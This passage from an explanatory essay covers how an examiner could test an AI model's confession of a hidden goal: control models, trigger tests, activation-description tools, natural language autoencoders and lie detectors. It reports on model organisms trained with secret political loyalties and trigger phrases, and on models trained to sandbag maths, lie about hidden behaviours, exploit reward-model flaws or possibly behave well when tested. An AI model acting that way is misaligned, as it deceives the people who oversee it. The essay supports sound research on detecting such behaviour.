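However, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also looked loyal in 70 percent of its conversations, compared with 40 percent for the trained version. An examiner who tested only the trained model might have taken the 40 percent as confirmation. At face value, the two rates give a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which would count against the confession. The samples are too small to support that conclusion, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (about 22 to 61 percent for the trained model and 48 to 85 percent for the untrained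 one), but they give no reason to think that the trained model was more loyal.

The untrained model may have helped with extreme requests no matter who made them. Training on thousands of refusals may have made the other model more cautious. Whatever the reason, the examiner has to run the same conversations on a control model, preferably a benign twin of the suspect model.

A second control is to change the beneficiary named in the prompts. Lamerton and Roger used their five questioning methods on the trained 7-billion-parameter model, with both the politician and the trigger in the prompts, and saw the loyalty 18 percent of the time. With four other politicians' names, they saw it only 4 to 8 percent of the time. The examiner should make this swap on the control model too, in case models in general treat the original politician differently.

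### What the behaviour can and cannot show

Even a clear difference from the control may show only a habit. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to respond to the phrase "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" by declaring its love for the politician. After fewer than 1,000 examples, it did so every time. If that model confessed to a secret loyalty, testing the trigger would fully confirm its account, even though it might have learned only a fixed reply.

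A goal should also affect behaviour in situations the model has not met before. Cooney and colleagues tested this with model organisms trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English. The new questions included a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised the mathematics in words. On average, the models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of such questions. An examiner could likewise predict what a confessed goal would lead a model to do in an unfamiliar task, then check whether the suspect does it more often than the controls. If it does, a simple fixed reply is a less likely explanation, though a broad habit could still produce the same result.

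The confession may be true even if the behaviour does not appear. A model might recognise the test and behave well, or the test might fail to bring out the behaviour for some other reason. Lamerton and Roger also trained three versions on data that was mostly ordinary conversations. These showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of the standard test conversations. But when the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, it brought out the loyalty in only 3 of 20 conversations with one version and in none with the other two. The auditor's conversations may have differed from the training examples in a way that kept the loyalty from appearing.

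### Describing a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built tools that use a second language model to describe these activations in words. If such a tool described a hidden goal that the suspect had confessed to, the description would not necessarily be independent confirmation, because the second model can guess too.

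Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of these tools on questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate them. For example, one model reads a text about the United States, and the tool uses a second model to name the country's currency from the first model's activations. Li and colleagues compared this with giving the second model the text instead of the activations.

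| Model | Better tool | Other tool | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of question. The text alone was enough to match or beat both tools, so a high score on these benchmarks does not show that a tool reveals anything about the first model beyond the text that model read. Li and colleagues also reconstructed much of the original text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the better tool's on most kinds of question. In a further experiment, when the second model had information the first lacked, its answers often came from that information.

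This is a serious problem for checking a confession because the interview text contains the examiner's suspicions and the model's answers. A tool that can recover that text from the activations could describe a goal of sabotaging monitoring tools even if the model has no such goal.

### Good scores for invented descriptions

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, has a built-in test. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a result no better than always giving the average activation.

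*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a description must be true to score well. Training normally begins with examples in which Claude guesses what a model was thinking as it read a passage. The researchers trained one autoencoder this way and another on examples in which they had told Claude to make false statements. The first scored 0.70, but only 7.6 percent of its claims were true. The second scored 0.68, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still false or nonsensical at the end of training.

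One possible explanation is that both versions usually got the last word of the passage right, and that word carries much of the information needed for the reconstruction. The false claims might also have followed patterns that the second copy could learn to decode. The experiment used one small, fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, so larger autoencoders may be more accurate. According to the same researchers, 64 percent of the claims that Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 made about themes were true, compared with 28 percent for named things such as people and 24 percent for finer details.

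The tool is most reliable on the theme of a hidden goal. The theme is usually the easiest part to guess, so confirming it helps an examiner least.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation without correctly explaining what that activation does. They prefer a check that does not depend on the description. In one experiment they discuss, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers had been wrong about what the signal represented, the answer should not have changed that way.

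### How the developers defend their tools

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced Anthropic's version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, before the experiment with false statements. They acknowledged that the descriptions often invent specifics, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming any finding by another method.

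They also give examples where this worked. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. This is much better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because the tool led the researchers to a fact they did not know and could then check.

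In another test, AI investigators examined a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Investigators with the autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if it showed that the model knew about the flaws as a documented phenomenon. A model that had only read about the flaws would also meet this criterion, so success would not by itself show that the model had a goal of exploiting them. The autoencoder also began as a copy of the investigated model, so it may have already known about the flaws.

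Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a direct question, because a question gives the tool something to guess from. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, have the same problem. Anthropic reports that its oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of finding secrets or misalignment trained into models, but warns that they might "confabulate plausible guesses".

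### Detecting whether the confession is a lie

A lie detector might avoid the problem of guessing, since it tests whether the model believes its confession, not whether the details are right. The table breaks down the median results for Cooney and colleagues' four detectors on model organisms that denied their hidden behaviours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.50.

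| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.50 |
| Internal activity during the suspected lie | 0.52 |
| Internal activity while answering "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| The model's written reasoning, read by another AI | 0.82 |

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers chose their examples. To make sure the models really were lying, they kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. They point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection.

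If a detector is equally accurate on lies and honest answers, its judgment that a confession is honest has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 at a score of 0.65 and about 4.6 at a score of 0.82. From a prior of 10 percent, that judgment would raise the probability of a hidden goal to 17 and 34 percent, respectively.

Those figures may not apply to confessions. The experiment tested models that falsely denied a hidden behaviour they had, not models that confessed to one they lacked. When training the detector that uses the question "did you lie?", Cooney and colleagues discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed to lying. And a model that has convinced itself its guess is true would not be lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag its confession.

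The model's written reasoning may be more useful for catching guesses than for catching lies. A model with no hidden goal might write that the examiner probably suspects monitoring tools, so it should name them. Reasoning like this would undermine the confession, but its absence would prove little, since models can make some inferences without writing them down.

### When new evidence repeats the same guess

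Evidence from inside the model can depend on the same idea that produced the confession. Suppose that 90 percent of models with the hidden goal name monitoring tools, as do 60 percent of models without it. A tool that reads their activations during the interview describes sabotage of monitoring tools in 80 percent of the models with the goal and 30 percent of those without it. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and about 2.7, and multiplying them to get 4 is valid only if the two results are independent within each group.

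But suppose that, among goal-free models, the tool gives this description for half of those that have just named monitoring tools and for none of the others. Then 30 percent of goal-free models produce both pieces of evidence. If the two are independent among models with the goal, 72 percent of those models produce both, so the true ratio is 2.4. If the tool just repeated what the model had said, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

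The examiner can reduce this overlap by using activations recorded before the interview, while the model was doing ordinary work. Behavioural tests should use a copy of the model that has not seen the confession. Both tests still need controls, because any model writing monitoring software will represent the concept of monitoring, even if it has no hidden goal.

The examiner's expectations can also connect the two pieces of evidence, because someone who has read the confession may see support for it in a vague description. To prevent this, the examiner could collect descriptions from the suspect and four goal-free models, all doing the same tasks. A reader who does not know which is which would then choose the description that best fits the confession. A reader choosing at random would pick the suspect one time in five, so a single correct choice would be modest evidence, but the examiner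 could repeat the exercise with new tasks and new readers. If readers keep choosing the suspect, its activations differ from those of the other models in a way that fits the confession, though a habit with no goal behind it could also explain the difference.
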